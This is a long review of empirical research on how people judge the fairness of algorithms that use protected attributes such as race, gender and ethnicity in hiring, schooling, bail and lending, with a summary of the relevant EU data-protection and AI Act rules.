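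Wang and colleagues tested whether people value an appeal only because it can correct mistakes. If so, an appeal should matter more to them when the system wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants than when it rejects 10%, because three times as many people would need it. But offering an appeal had almost the same effect in both cases, with a difference of 0.1 percentage points (90% confidence interval −2.0 to 2.2). The researchers had decided in advance to count any change within 5 points as negligible. The changes for the opt-out and the bias audit were also negligible by this standard. The effect of human involvement was 4.6 points smaller at the highest error rate, though this difference was not significant in a second statistical model.

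The result counts against the idea that people value appeals only for correcting mistakes. Wang and colleagues consider it consistent with people valuing procedure partly for its own sake, such as for the respect it shows. But they say job seekers may instead have doubted that appeals work at a company that makes so many mistakes, or assumed that a company offering an appeal makes fewer mistakes than stated. I also suspect that many picked the list with more good features without working out how useful an appeal would be at each error rate.

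The experiment didn't vary which data the systems used, so it can't show whether an appeal or an opt-out would make people more willing to accept the use of their ethnicity. The bias audit, the feature most directly about discrimination, had the smallest effect. Job seekers may have been concerned about discrimination but valued the audit less because it gives a rejected applicant no way to challenge the decision.

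### An appeal against a decision based on race

An older study, *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (2022), is the closest test of whether procedure can make the use of a protected attribute acceptable. In it, Martin and Waldman ran nine surveys, each with about 400 to 500 US crowdworkers. Participants read short descriptions of companies using algorithms to choose ads or songs, remove videos, hire people or handle insurance claims. They then used a slider from −100 to 100 to rate how far they agreed that the decision was legitimate.

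Some descriptions included the outcome, such as whether an applicant got the job. Some added, "It turns out, the decision was partly based on" the person's online activity, the day of the week, or the person's race and ethnicity. Some also described a safeguard, such as the right to appeal to a review board. These are the average ratings, across all the kinds of decision:

| What participants read | No safeguard | Appeal |
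|---|---|---|
| Good outcome | 33 | 36 |
| Bad outcome | −4 | 18 |
| Partly based on the day of the week | −22 | −13 |
| Partly based on race | −34 | −32 |
| Partly based on race, good outcome | −34 | −25 |
| Partly based on race, bad outcome | −44 | −33 |

An appeal made a bad outcome seem much more legitimate when participants read nothing about race. When they read that the decision was partly based on race but weren't told the outcome, an appeal made no significant difference. Using race also lowered the rating of a good outcome by 67 points, so people objected to it even when the person got what they wanted.

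Ratings in the last two rows are about 10 points higher with an appeal, but this difference probably isn't an effect of the appeal in particular. The two columns come from different surveys, and ratings in the survey with safeguards were about 11 points higher overall. Within that survey, decisions with an appeal scored less than 2 points higher than decisions where the company only notified people that a computer had decided, and that difference could be due to chance.

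In a survey that didn't mention outcomes or race, an appeal scored 4.5 points higher than notice, while two other safeguards, an impact assessment and a professional overseeing the algorithm, each scored more than 6 points lower. This doesn't necessarily contradict the job seekers' strong preference for human involvement, because a person who oversees an algorithm may not make the decision.

None of the descriptions said that the person had agreed to the use of their race. The words "it turns out" also suggest that the company had hidden this, so participants may have objected partly to the secrecy. Consent could remove that objection. It wouldn't remove the objection to using the day of the week, which isn't private or even a fact about the person. People presumably objected to that because it was irrelevant.

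### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organizations from processing data that reveal a person's ethnic origin, religion or health, among other things, unless an exception applies. Gender isn't on this list. One exception is explicit consent, but people must give it freely. The regulation's preamble says that consent shouldn't count where there is a clear imbalance of power, particularly when a public authority asks for it. Consent is therefore a poor legal basis for a state school to process such data, and often for an employer too.

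The GDPR also restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone. An organization that relies on a contract or consent to make such decisions must at least let people get a human to intervene, give their view and contest the result.

Consent to the use of data doesn't make discrimination lawful. With narrow exceptions, EU equality law forbids employers from rejecting applicants because of their sex or ethnicity, whatever the applicants agreed to.

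The EU's AI Act adds rules for high-risk uses, which include software that sorts CVs or scores exams, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. It is less clear whether a dropout warning system that only offers help would count. Organizations that use high-risk hiring systems will have to ensure human oversight, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties for high-risk uses in education and employment until December 2, 2027. One reason, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, was that the technical standards weren't ready. The duties will cover a hiring tool already on the market by then only if its design changes significantly. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

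Some of the Act's bans have applied since February 2025. One prohibits emotion recognition in workplaces and education, which would cover the facial-expression software in Han's study. Another prohibits using biometric data to deduce certain protected characteristics, such as race from a person's face. A student or employee can't waive these bans by consenting.

The 2026 regulation also lets companies use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias in AI systems. They may do so only when it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, won't work. They must also restrict access to the data and delete them afterward. Because this permission doesn't depend on consent, an employer may be able to check for discrimination using an applicant's ethnicity without asking the applicant to agree. The employer still can't use ethnicity to reject the applicant,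 even if the applicant consents.

### Would consent make the use of ethnicity acceptable?

No study seems to have directly tested whether consent makes the use of protected attributes acceptable. A test would have to vary both whether an algorithm uses a protected attribute and whether people can refuse without losing anything. Martin and Waldman varied the use of race and the right to appeal, but not consent.

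Consent probably removes some objections but not the main ones. It can address complaints about secrecy or intrusion, which may be much of what people dislike about insurers using grocery purchases. But it doesn't make ethnicity any more relevant to a job or stop an employer from judging an applicant by what other people have done.

Luck egalitarianism is a partial exception. If Jack knows that using his gender could lower his score and freely agrees to it, a low score starts to look like option luck, the result of a gamble he could have declined. But this holds only if he can decline without being worse off, which can be hard to arrange, as the case of the engineering firm's applicants shows.

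Consent also does least to answer objections about groups. If using ethnicity as a predictor demeans an ethnic minority, as Hellman's account suggests it might, one applicant's permission doesn't resolve the objection for its other members.

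## Who disagrees about which predictors are fair?

In US surveys, people's politics predict their ratings of predictors more reliably than their gender, race or age do. The evidence is patchy that members of a minority object more than other people to the use of ethnicity, which might demean them, or that men don't mind an algorithm that favors men. People also judge an algorithm more positively when it has just decided in their favor.

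### Liberals and conservatives

*Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* examines which kinds of people rate predictors differently. Its two versions report partly conflicting results. In the first, 203 US crowdworkers rated how fair it was for a bail algorithm to use each of seven facts about a defendant, including race, gender and age. The final version repeated the survey in December 2021 with 329 people and eight predictors. In both surveys, respondents placed themselves on a five-point scale from very liberal to very conservative.

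In the final version, each step toward the conservative end went with a rating about 0.24 points higher on a seven-point scale, averaged over the eight predictors. The table shows what the statistical model implies for the two ends of the political scale. (The figures are for a non-white woman aged 18 to 24 with no degree and no experience of bail hearings, juries or legal work, because the model starts from that group.)

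| Predictor | Very liberal | Very conservative |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the current charge | 5.7 | 6.5 |
| Seriousness of the current charge | 5.7 | 6.5 |
| Number of prior offenses | 5.4 | 6.2 |
| Juvenile felonies | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| Juvenile misdemeanors | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| Age | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| Gender | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Race | 1.1 | 1.8 |

Conservatives rate race as fairer to use than liberals do, but even the most conservative respondents would rate it below 2 out of 7. The gap between conservatives and liberals is twice as large for juvenile misdemeanors. All the political groups rank the predictors in nearly the same order. The right-hand column is less certain because few respondents called themselves very conservative.

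Gender was the only predictor without a significant link to politics. This conflicts with the 2021 review by Starke and colleagues, which reports that conservatives accept gender and race more readily. The review's two sources for this are the 2018 bail survey, which left out gender and race, and the first version of *Dimensions of Diversity*. However, the final version doesn't rule out a small political gap over gender. Its estimate for gender is 0.10 points per step, and the 95% confidence interval (about −0.03 to 0.24) includes the estimate for race (0.19).

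The researchers relate the political gap to how people explain others' misfortunes. Conservatives tend to emphasize individual responsibility, while liberals tend to emphasize social structures. This plausibly explains the gap over juvenile offenses, which a liberal might blame on poverty or policing, but not the gap over race, because nobody is responsible for their race. Liberals may instead be thinking of who would lose out. Starke and colleagues report that when a predictor increased disparities between groups, liberals' fairness ratings fell much more than conservatives'. The liberals in Tetlock's insurance experiments reacted similarly.

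People also disagree about which groups have suffered discrimination. Lima and colleagues described algorithms without naming any groups, then asked participants which marginalized groups came to mind. Racial minorities came up in 82% of answers, and women or men in 23%. Liberals were more likely to mention each of these. Lima and colleagues think this helps explain why liberals and conservatives both reject algorithms that favor privileged groups but disagree about those that favor marginalized ones. However, participants named the groups after rating the algorithm, so some who disliked it may have been reluctant to name anyone it might help.

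### Gender, race and personal experience

In the first version of *Dimensions of Diversity*, how fair people considered age, gender and race as predictors depended on their own age, gender and race. The final version found no support for this pattern. Men did rate race about a quarter of a point fairer than other respondents, but the difference was barely statistically significant. The model estimated 80 such links, and about four would be significant by chance alone.

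Some other studies found that women object more than men do to the use of gender. Pierson's 2017 survey found this for an algorithm that recommends college courses. The women in Gajavalli's survey expected more harm than men did from using demographics to predict dropout, but not from using them in hiring. Lima and colleagues found no sign that men and other participants differed in how they judged fair, affirmative and discriminatory algorithms, in either hiring or bail. The gap may be specific to education, but two studies are too few to tell.

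Several studies have found a racial difference that runs against respondents' self-interest. White respondents rated the fairness of using juvenile felonies as a predictor 0.41 points lower than other respondents did, although young people of color are far more likely to be arrested. *Dimensions of Diversity* suggests that White respondents knew about this bias and wanted to give a socially acceptable answer. They may also have sincerely thought the predictor was unfair.

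People with direct experience of a bail hearing, their own or that of someone close to them, rated juvenile felonies 0.82 points lower than other respondents did and juvenile misdemeanors 0.70 points lower. Their ratings of race and gender were much like everyone else's. This group had fewer than 50 people. Less direct experience, such as having served on a jury or worked in law, made no clear difference. The equivalent group in education to those who had attended a hearing would be students whose school has labeled them high risk, and it would be useful to know which predictors they consider fair.

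### Passing or failing

Most of these surveys ask about an algorithm that judges someone else. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, gave people a personal stake. They told 579 workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site that the site was testing an algorithm for awarding a "Masters" qualification, which gives workers access to better-paid tasks. Each worker submitted an ID and received a pass or fail result. There was no algorithm, and the researchers chose the results at random.

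Beforehand, the workers saw a table of the algorithm's error rates. For half of them, the rates were about the same for every group. For the others, the algorithm was wrong about 2.6% of men and 10.7% of women, and the rates also differed widely by race and age. Workers then rated its fairness from 1 to 7. These are the ratings the statistical model implies for someone who had expected to pass:

| | Similar error rates | Unequal error rates |
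|---|---|---|
| Passed | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Failed | 3.9 | 3.5 |

Failing lowered workers' fairness ratings by 1.03 points, while unequal error rates lowered them by 0.40. Workers who passed therefore tended to rate the biased algorithm as fairer than workers who failed rated the unbiased one.

This doesn't necessarily mean that people care more about themselves than about discrimination. An error rate doesn't show who benefits, since the algorithm could have been wrong about women by passing too many of them. That may be why women reacted no more strongly than men to the unequal error rates. But one woman over 54 wrote that her sex and age gave her "at least 2 disadvantages with this system."

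Gender, age, race and education made no significant difference to fairness ratings overall, but failing to qualify for crowdwork lowered women's ratings by about half a point more than men's. It hardly changed the ratings of people with a postgraduate degree. Wang, Harper and Zhu suggest that education helps people see beyond their own interests. But only 70 participants had such a degree, and they may have cared less about qualifying.

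Workers who knew less about computers rated the algorithm slightly less fair. Similarly, Biały and colleagues report that people in the Netherlands who knew more about programming and algorithms considered automated decisions fairer. But Starke and colleagues cite another study in which people with more programming knowledge considered algorithms *less* fair.

### Belonging to the group that loses

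Gemalmaz and Yin (2024), in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models*, had participants play small business owners who applied to a biased AI for loans over several rounds. Each application cost 50 coins and paid 100 if the AI approved it, and participants could pay to try to improve their credit score. They expected to convert their remaining coins into real money. After each application, they saw how often the AI approved members of two groups with similar credit scores.

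In one experiment, with 368 people, the researchers assigned participants to a red or a blue group at random. In another, with 416, the groups were men and women. The fair AI treated both groups alike. The unfair AI's approval rate was 20 percentage points higher for red applicants than for blue ones with the same credit score, or for men than for women. The table shows average fairness ratings, out of a maximum of 30:

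| | Red and blue groups | Men and women |
|---|---|---|
| Fair AI, both groups | 18.8 | 18.9 |
| Unfair AI, favored group | 19.0 (red) | 18.92 (men) |
| Unfair AI, disfavored group | 17.0 (blue) | 17.30 (women) |

The men favored by the AI rated it no lower than participants rated the fair AI, even though they could see that women with similar scores were getting fewer loans. After adjusting for other differences, the favored men's ratings were 0.2 points higher than those for the fair AI, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.0 to 1.4, so the experiment can't rule out a small drop.

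Women lowered their ratings of the AI about as much when it favored men as blue participants did when it favored the red group. Blue participants were assigned to their group in the experiment, so they had no history of discrimination for belonging to it. If past discrimination made unequal treatment seem worse, we would expect women's ratings to drop more. Gemalmaz and Yin speculate that women were used to such bias and had adapted to it. Participants in both experiments may instead have been reacting mostly to their own group getting fewer loans. The estimates are too uncertain to rule out a moderate difference between the two experiments.

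A third experiment, again with red and blue groups, varied how hard it was to improve a credit score. When low scores were hard to improve, the disfavored group rated the biased AI 2.1 points lower than participants rated the fair AI. When low scores were easy to improve, the difference was 0.6 points and could be due to chance. People may mind bias less if they think they can overcome it through their own efforts, so control would matter somewhat in these judgments even when nobody can change their group.

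### Bad news from a person or a machine

People also favor their own interests when a human decides. *For Me or Against Me?* (Choi and Chao, 2024) reports six experiments with 2,794 people. In the first, 177 students in Asia imagined a dispute with another intern over credit for a project and a job offer. An HR manager or an AI system settled it in their favor or against them. Losing lowered the manager's fairness rating by 1.84 points out of 7 and the AI's by 0.89. People who won rated the two similarly, while people who lost rated the AI as fairer.

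A version with 421 Americans gave similar results. Another experiment, in which the decision-maker could fire an employee after a car accident, showed the same advantage for AI among 638 people outside the US, mostly Europeans and Africans. Participants in a further experiment considered AI less emotional than a human, which seems to be part of why they thought it fairer.

In Wang, Harper and Zhu's study, failing lowered participants' ratings by about a point, but a human decision-maker might have provoked a stronger reaction. People who lose out because of a biased algorithm may therefore be slower to suspect it than to suspect a biased manager.

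Choi and Chao tested whether a warning that AI can learn human biases would help. They asked 1,092 people to imagine that an AI or a human manager had refused them a bonus, and some of those in the AI group also read the warning. The warned participants' fairness ratings fell about midway between those for an AI without the warning and those for a human manager. Both gaps were small enough to be due to chance, so it is uncertain how much the warning helped.

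Job applicants may react differently from people who already belong to an organization. *Rejected by an AI?* reports that earlier studies found AI comparatively unfair in personnel selection. Choi and Chao point out that their participants imagined already belonging to the organization and had something to lose, whereas applicants hope to gain something.

None of these experiments on self-interest asked people to rate a predictor. Martin and Waldman's participants did react to the use of race, but they were judging decisions about someone else. Researchers could test the role of self-interest by giving people two scores, one calculated with their gender and one without it, and asking whether using gender was fair. If self-interest matters, people who get a better score when gender is used should object less than people who get a worse one.

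### Other countries

In *Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders*, Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,000 people each in China, France, Japan and the US. Respondents chose among four rules for fair outcomes, rather than judging which predictors were fair, in scenarios that included hiring men and women for a sales job.

Suppose 100 men and 50 women apply to a company, 60 of the men and 20 of the women are qualified, and the company hires 24 qualified people. Under the rule of equal numbers, it hires 12 men and 12 women. If it hires the same share of each group's applicants, it hires 16 men and 8 women. If it hires the same share of each group's *qualified* applicants, it hires 18 men and 6 women. The fourth rule adds that if the company hires unqualified people by mistake, it must also hire the same share of each group's unqualified applicants.

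French respondents most often chose equal numbers, while Japanese and American respondents most often chose equal shares of the qualified. Chinese respondents most often chose the fourth rule, though their choices varied with the scenario. Choices depended more on country than on gender or religion, and people of the same ethnicity chose differently in different countries.

These differences may partly reflect how well people understood the rules. Sasaki and colleagues analyzed only the answers of people who got at least four of eight comprehension questions right, which left 512 people in China, 496 in Japan, 284 in the US and 241 in France. If each question had four options, about 11% of people who guessed every answer would pass. The French preference for equal numbers could therefore come partly from people who picked the simplest rule, or the first one on the list, as the researchers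 acknowledge.

Newer work has begun to cover other countries. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) reports preliminary results from Bangladesh, where respondents, mostly university students, worried about biased outcomes and wanted more user control. *AI-based interviews and applicant perceptions*, which covers China and Pakistan, notes that researchers have paid little attention to cultural differences in how applicants react to AI interviews. There still seems to be no survey comparing how people in different countries judge the use of gender and ethnicity to predict dropout or job performance.

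Within the US, relying on online panels may be less of a problem for average ratings of race. *Dimensions of Diversity* had respondents who were younger, more educated, more liberal and more often White than the population, but it estimated that a sample one full step more liberal than the public would rate race only about 0.2 points lower. Researchers can't make such a correction for countries where nobody has asked the question, and the law can make asking harder. Sasaki and colleagues, for example, didn't record their French respondents' ethnicity because of legal restrictions.

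## Do these judgments change whether people accept AI in education and hiring?

Martin and Waldman found that people consider a decision less legitimate when they learn that an algorithm took race into account. It is less clear whether this makes people oppose any use of AI in schools and hiring. Most studies of acceptance compare a machine with a person who has the same information, so they measure objections to machines, not to predictors. Those objections are strong in hiring but weaker in education, where many parents prefer an algorithm to the methods schools use now.

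### How parents would share out tutors

Johnson and Zhang (2025), in *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness*, surveyed a representative sample of 4,378 US parents. The parents read about a school district that couldn't afford tutors for everyone who had fallen behind during the pandemic. The district was considering switching to an algorithm that predicted which students would have to repeat ninth grade. Each parent compared the algorithm with one of four methods the district might already be using. Every method used family finances and school performance, so parents were mainly judging how the district would use this information, not which information it used.

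Between 54% and 56% of parents thought the algorithm was fairer than a counselor's judgment or requests from parents. More thought it was fairer than a simple rule with an income cut-off (61%) or a weighted lottery (81%).

Almost all parents wanted tutors to go to the students who needed them most, which is why they disliked the lottery. They disagreed about whether an algorithm's lack of personal knowledge of the student was good or bad. Among parents with a college degree, 70% thought the algorithm fairer than requests from parents, compared with 40% of those with no more than a high school education. So did 62% of liberals, compared with 32% of conservatives. Johnson and Zhang had also expected differences by race and ethnicity, but found few consistent ones.

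Some parents may have supported the algorithm because of what they assumed about its predictors. One parent liked it because it "doesn't care who the student is, what color they are". The algorithm in the survey didn't use race, but Wisconsin's did, and this parent might have judged that one differently. Another parent preferred the algorithm to the simple rule because "family income should not be a determining factor", although the algorithm also used family finances, less visibly than the rule's income cut-off.

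The parents then read that the algorithm had no records from the previous schools of students who moved a lot, so it wrongly rated them as low need and never recommended a tutor for them. Many of these students came from poorer families. Before reading this, 63% of parents had called the algorithm fairer. Afterward, 43% said the district should use it. Of those who had first preferred the algorithm, 37% now recommended against it, including about 44% of those with no more than a high school education and 34% of those with a degree.

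The drop from 63% to 43% doesn't isolate the effect of learning about the algorithm's flaw, because the first question was about fairness and the second was about what the district should do. Parents also read nothing about flaws in the other methods. Even so, most parents who had supported the algorithm still did after learning that it consistently failed a disadvantaged group.

### Exam grades and a school's past results

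Students in England reacted very differently to an algorithm in 2020, after the government canceled exams because of the pandemic. Teachers ranked their students and proposed a grade for each. The exams regulator, Ofqual, then adjusted the A-level grades, which decide university places, with an algorithm that relied heavily on how each school's earlier students had done. The algorithm lowered nearly 40% of the teachers' proposed grades. A strong student at a school with weak results had little chance of a top grade. Students in small classes, which are more common at private schools, largely kept the grades their teachers proposed.

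Students protested in the streets, and within days the government went back to the teachers' grades. Many of the protesters objected to being judged by their school or neighborhood, and so indirectly by their social class, instead of by their own work. The algorithm didn't use gender or ethnicity, so objections to a predictor can help end the use of a system even when the predictor isn't a protected attribute.

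This case can't show how much of the anger was about the predictor. Going back to teachers' grades removed both the algorithm and the school's past results, and it raised many students' grades. Some protesters had also just lost a university place.

Students may care more about the result than about who decides. In *AI-Based Decision Making*, Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in real courses at a German university. They asked 329 students which topics they wanted to work on, then told some that their lecturer had assigned the topics and others that an AI had. The procedure was the same for both groups, and they considered it equally fair and trusted it equally. Students who liked their topic rated the process much more highly, although being annoyed by the process may also have made some students like their topic less.

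A presentation topic matters much less than an exam grade. Esch and colleagues cite one study in which students thought professors graded more fairly than AI, and another in which students thought an algorithm made fairer admissions decisions than a human committee. So students don't seem to have a single attitude toward AI across all university decisions.

### Why applicants dislike being judged by AI

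Resistance is much stronger in hiring. In the RAND report *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm*, Treyger, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked 5,000 US adults about a well-qualified applicant who sent in a résumé, recorded a video interview and didn't get the job. About half read that human resources staff had assessed the applicant, and the rest read that an AI had done so in the same way.

| Respondents' view of the process | AI decided | Staff decided |
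|---|---|---|
| It was unfair | 65.3% | 23.4% |
| It may not identify the best candidates | 79.8% | 59.8% |
| It is not transparent | 60.0% | 50.9% |
| It may be biased against certain groups | 55.3% | 52.5% |

The gap is 42 percentage points for unfairness but only 3 for bias. Among respondents who considered the process unfair, those who had read about human staff were more likely to suspect bias (73%, compared with 63%). People also expect discrimination from recruiters, so the expectation that AI will discriminate doesn't seem to be the main reason they dislike it in hiring.

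White respondents also penalized the AI more, relative to human staff, than minority respondents did. This may be because people who have faced discrimination from recruiters see less to lose in replacing recruiters with AI.

People feel much the same when they imagine being the applicant. Lavanchy, Reichert and colleagues asked crowdworkers to do this in the four studies of *Applicants' Fairness Perceptions of Algorithm-driven Hiring Procedures*. The crowdworkers thought hiring was less fair when an algorithm drove the process than when a person decided, with or without an algorithm's help. They thought so whether or not the outcome was good for them, so disappointment alone doesn't explain their objection.

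One likely reason is that they thought an algorithm wouldn't recognize what made them unique. This resembles the complaint about stereotyping but is much broader. An applicant can feel that an algorithm overlooked her individuality even if it considered only her experience and qualifications, so removing gender and ethnicity from the predictors wouldn't satisfy her.

Some of the resistance comes from the same features that should make algorithms fairer. *Robots are judging me* (Hilliard, Guenole and Leutner, 2022) reviewed seven studies of algorithmic recruitment. People often accepted that algorithms were more objective than recruiters, but they missed human contact and felt they had less chance to influence the result. (Two of the three authors worked for companies in this business, Holistic AI and HireVue.) This might also explain why parents are more open to an algorithm that assigns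 tutors, because students don't have to impress anyone to get a tutor, while job applicants expect a chance to make their case.

### What the polls show

Large polls of Americans show similar resistance. Treyger and colleagues report that in a 2018 Pew Research Center poll, 57% thought automated résumé screening was not very fair or not fair at all, and 66% thought the same of automated analysis of video interviews. In a December 2022 Pew poll of about 11,000 adults, 71% opposed letting AI make the final hiring decision, and 66% said they wouldn't want to apply to an employer that used AI to help make hiring decisions.

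Pew's respondents were more optimistic about AI's effect on discrimination. Among those who saw racial or ethnic bias in hiring as a problem, 53% thought that using AI more would reduce the bias, and 13% thought it would make the bias worse. People can therefore dislike a machine choosing employees and still believe that it would treat ethnic groups more equally.

AI has become far more common since 2022, so opinions may have shifted. A smaller survey from 2025 suggests that people still find automated decisions much less acceptable than human ones. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) asked each of 777 people in the US about one of four kinds of decisions. Among those asked about hiring, 75.8% found it acceptable for employees to assess applicants, and 44.3% for an automated system to do so.

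People's answers to a pollster may also differ from what they do when they need a job. For example, the job seekers who doubted the legitimacy of AI hiring still intended to apply.

### Separating the predictor from the machine

The clearest way to separate the two objections is to vary both the data and the decision-maker, as Kern, Gerdon and colleagues (2022) did in *Humans versus machines*. They surveyed 3,930 people from a random sample of the German population. Each person read four short descriptions of decisions, one each about banking, jobs, prison and unemployment. In some, a computer program decided alone. In others, an employee decided after seeing either the program's recommendation or only information it provided. Some versions used only data closely related to the decision, such as someone's past employment, while others added information about the person from the internet.

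People found decisions less fair when the program used information from the internet. They also found them less fair when no human was involved, especially in decisions about jobs and prison. On average, they thought it about as fair for an employee to follow up on a recommendation as to decide without one. Keeping a human in charge may therefore satisfy most people who object to an employer's use of automated decisions, but not necessarily people who object to its use of information from the internet.

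Information from the internet isn't a protected attribute, so we can infer little about gender or ethnicity from the size of the effect. But the same design would work for those attributes. If using gender lowered the fairness rating of a dropout score by one point, whether a counselor or an algorithm calculated it, people would be objecting to the use of gender itself. If it lowered the rating by one point for the counselor and two for the algorithm, they would object more when an algorithm uses gender.

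Kern and colleagues also asked how *acceptable* each way of deciding was. The answers closely tracked the fairness ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean that both sets of answers were in the same order. But people answered both questions about the same text on the same kind of scale, and some may have given their overall impression twice. The correlation therefore doesn't show that making a system fairer would make it more acceptable. In the experiment by Morse and colleagues, applicants who were promised that an algorithm ignored gender and race found it slightly fairer but weren't clearly keener to apply.

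### Offering help or taking something away

People seem to judge predictions a little more favorably when an institution uses them to help someone. Kern's respondents thought it fairer to use a computer program for offering unemployed people support than for cutting their benefits, and fairer to use one for hiring people than for dismissing them during a trial period. Banking showed no such difference, and the differences in the other two areas were slight in the raw averages.

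The jobs comparison doesn't fully answer the question about rejection. Kern and colleagues counted hiring as help, but a hiring program turns down most applicants, so people who read "hiring" may have thought of either being hired or being rejected. The unemployment comparison is clearer, because a person either gets extra support or loses money.

If the same leniency extends to protected attributes, people should mind less if a school uses Jack's gender to offer him a tutor than if an employer uses it to turn him down. Nobody seems to have tested this, and there are reasons to doubt the difference would be large. Participants in Lima and colleagues' study disliked algorithms that gave priority to marginalized groups, although these were meant to help those groups. The US students surveyed by Gajavalli and colleagues were mostly about as worried when a tool used demographics to predict dropout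 as when it used them for hiring. However, the survey described a tool that decides which students are at risk, with no mention of help for them.

The distinction also becomes less clear when help is scarce. Johnson and Zhang describe students who moved around a lot and missed out on tutors they needed, though they lost nothing they already had. The worst mistake is often to overlook someone when the aim is to help, and to pick out someone who doesn't deserve it when the aim is to punish.

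### When people get angry

In the studies so far, people judged a system before they knew that it discriminated by gender or ethnicity. People strongly dislike AI in hiring, but in eight studies from 2022, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues found that they are less outraged when an algorithm unfairly rejects women than when a person does (*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*).

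The first of the eight studies drew on a tool that Amazon developed to rate résumés from one to five stars. The tool marked down résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain", and Amazon abandoned it. Participants read about similar discrimination by either an algorithm or a human recruiter. Across the eight studies, which included a sample of Norwegian tech workers, people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a human did, and less likely to hold the company responsible. They were also less likely to find the company legally liable.

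This seems to be because people don't think of an algorithm as prejudiced. They were more outraged when the algorithm came from male programmers at a company known for sexist practices. People also praised companies less when an algorithm, rather than employees, reduced gender inequality.

If people think an algorithm can't express disrespect, this fits Hallsson and Hvid's finding that people judge discrimination partly by the disrespect it expresses. It also means that an employer might face less protest for using gender if an algorithm makes the decision, even though women lose just as many jobs.

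The finding isn't settled. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies with 1,252 people, who saw an algorithm as more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. Yochanan Bigman also led the earlier work, so the disagreement isn't simply between rival teams. Treyger and colleagues also found that people were slightly more likely to take legal action against an unfair decision by an algorithm than by a human. However, their respondents imagined that the decision had gone against them, while Bigman's judged what a company had done to others.

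### What people give up for fairness

People can object to bias and still tolerate it if the alternative seems worse. Bosri and colleagues tested this by offering four versions of an automated hiring system. One strongly favored brunettes but was otherwise correct about who should be hired. Another didn't favor brunettes at all but was highly incorrect. The other two had some of each problem. Other questions set bias against privacy or the risk of someone tampering with the system.

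These are the shares of people in the hiring version who chose one of the two less biased options:

| What they had to give up for less bias | Chose less bias |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 32% |
| Privacy: an employee could find out whether a particular person's sensitive data helped train the system | 76% |
| Privacy: an employee could estimate how many women were in the training data | 67% |
| Protection against tampering | 51% |

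In the hiring version, people were willing to give up privacy for fairness, but most were not willing to give up accuracy. In the mortgage and insurance versions, most people preferred privacy to fairness. People may consider fairness especially important in hiring, or care more about keeping financial and medical information private.

The preference for accuracy fits Albach's results, but it was weaker in hiring than in the other three settings, where people favored the most accurate option by a statistically significant margin. Only about 100 people answered each of these questions.

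Participants also faced an extreme choice between bias and accuracy. A system that is highly inaccurate about who should be hired is unfair to nearly everyone, and participants often treated fairness and accuracy as parts of the same thing. Removing protected attributes can reduce accuracy far less, as in the dropout models by Yu and colleagues. Hair color also isn't a protected attribute, so someone who accepts an algorithm that favors brunettes might reject one that favors men.

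### Do people follow biased advice?

Correcting an AI system while choosing between applicants takes more effort than rating one in a survey. In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) had 260 German speakers, most with no experience in human resources, test what they believed was a hiring algorithm. For each of two jobs, participants saw eight male applicants, each with a photo, a short work history and a score from 0 to 100 that participants could change with a slider.

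In the unbiased version, equally qualified applicants got nearly the same score. In the biased version, applicants with Turkish names and photos scored 10 points lower than equally qualified Germans. The table shows how far participants changed the scores of the first German and the first Turkish applicant for a job as a manager:

| | Unbiased algorithm | Biased algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| German applicant | −3.7 | −6.4 |
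| Turkish applicant | +0.8 | +4.7 |

These changes shifted the gap between the two applicants in the Turkish applicant's favor by 4.5 points with the unbiased algorithm and 11.1 points with the biased one. Participants therefore undid roughly 6.6 points of the 10-point bias, the difference between the two shifts. The correction was smaller for the other pairs and averaged about 4 points across both jobs and both pairs of German and Turkish applicants.

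So participants only partly corrected the biased advice, but they did better than those in the résumé-screening experiment by Wilson and colleagues. The German participants may have found the bias easier to correct because they could compare similar applicants side by side and adjust each score a little.

Participants may not have corrected the scores out of a principle about ethnicity. Only 41% of those who had used the biased algorithm said it favored Germans, compared with 12% of those who had used the unbiased one. Participants who changed the scores more were no more likely to report the bias. Many had probably just compared a score with a work history and thought the score was too low. People with more negative feelings toward Turkish people noticed the bias less often, but these feelings explained only about 5% of the variation.

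The algorithm then presented two finalists, whom the researchers had picked in advance. The biased version never included a Turkish applicant. Participants were dissatisfied with 60% of its selections, compared with 50% of those from the unbiased version. Dissatisfied participants could name one thing that should count for more. Across both versions, they asked for more experienced applicants 101 times and for applicants from different backgrounds 44 times.

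Participants did rate the biased algorithm as less fair than the unbiased one, at 3.24 out of 5 compared with 3.67. Among those who used the biased version, people who noticed the bias rated it 2.44, while the others rated it 3.80, about the same as the unbiased algorithm. Using the biased version didn't make participants more negative about algorithms in general. Those who noticed the bias were more negative, but they may have been more suspicious of algorithms to begin with.
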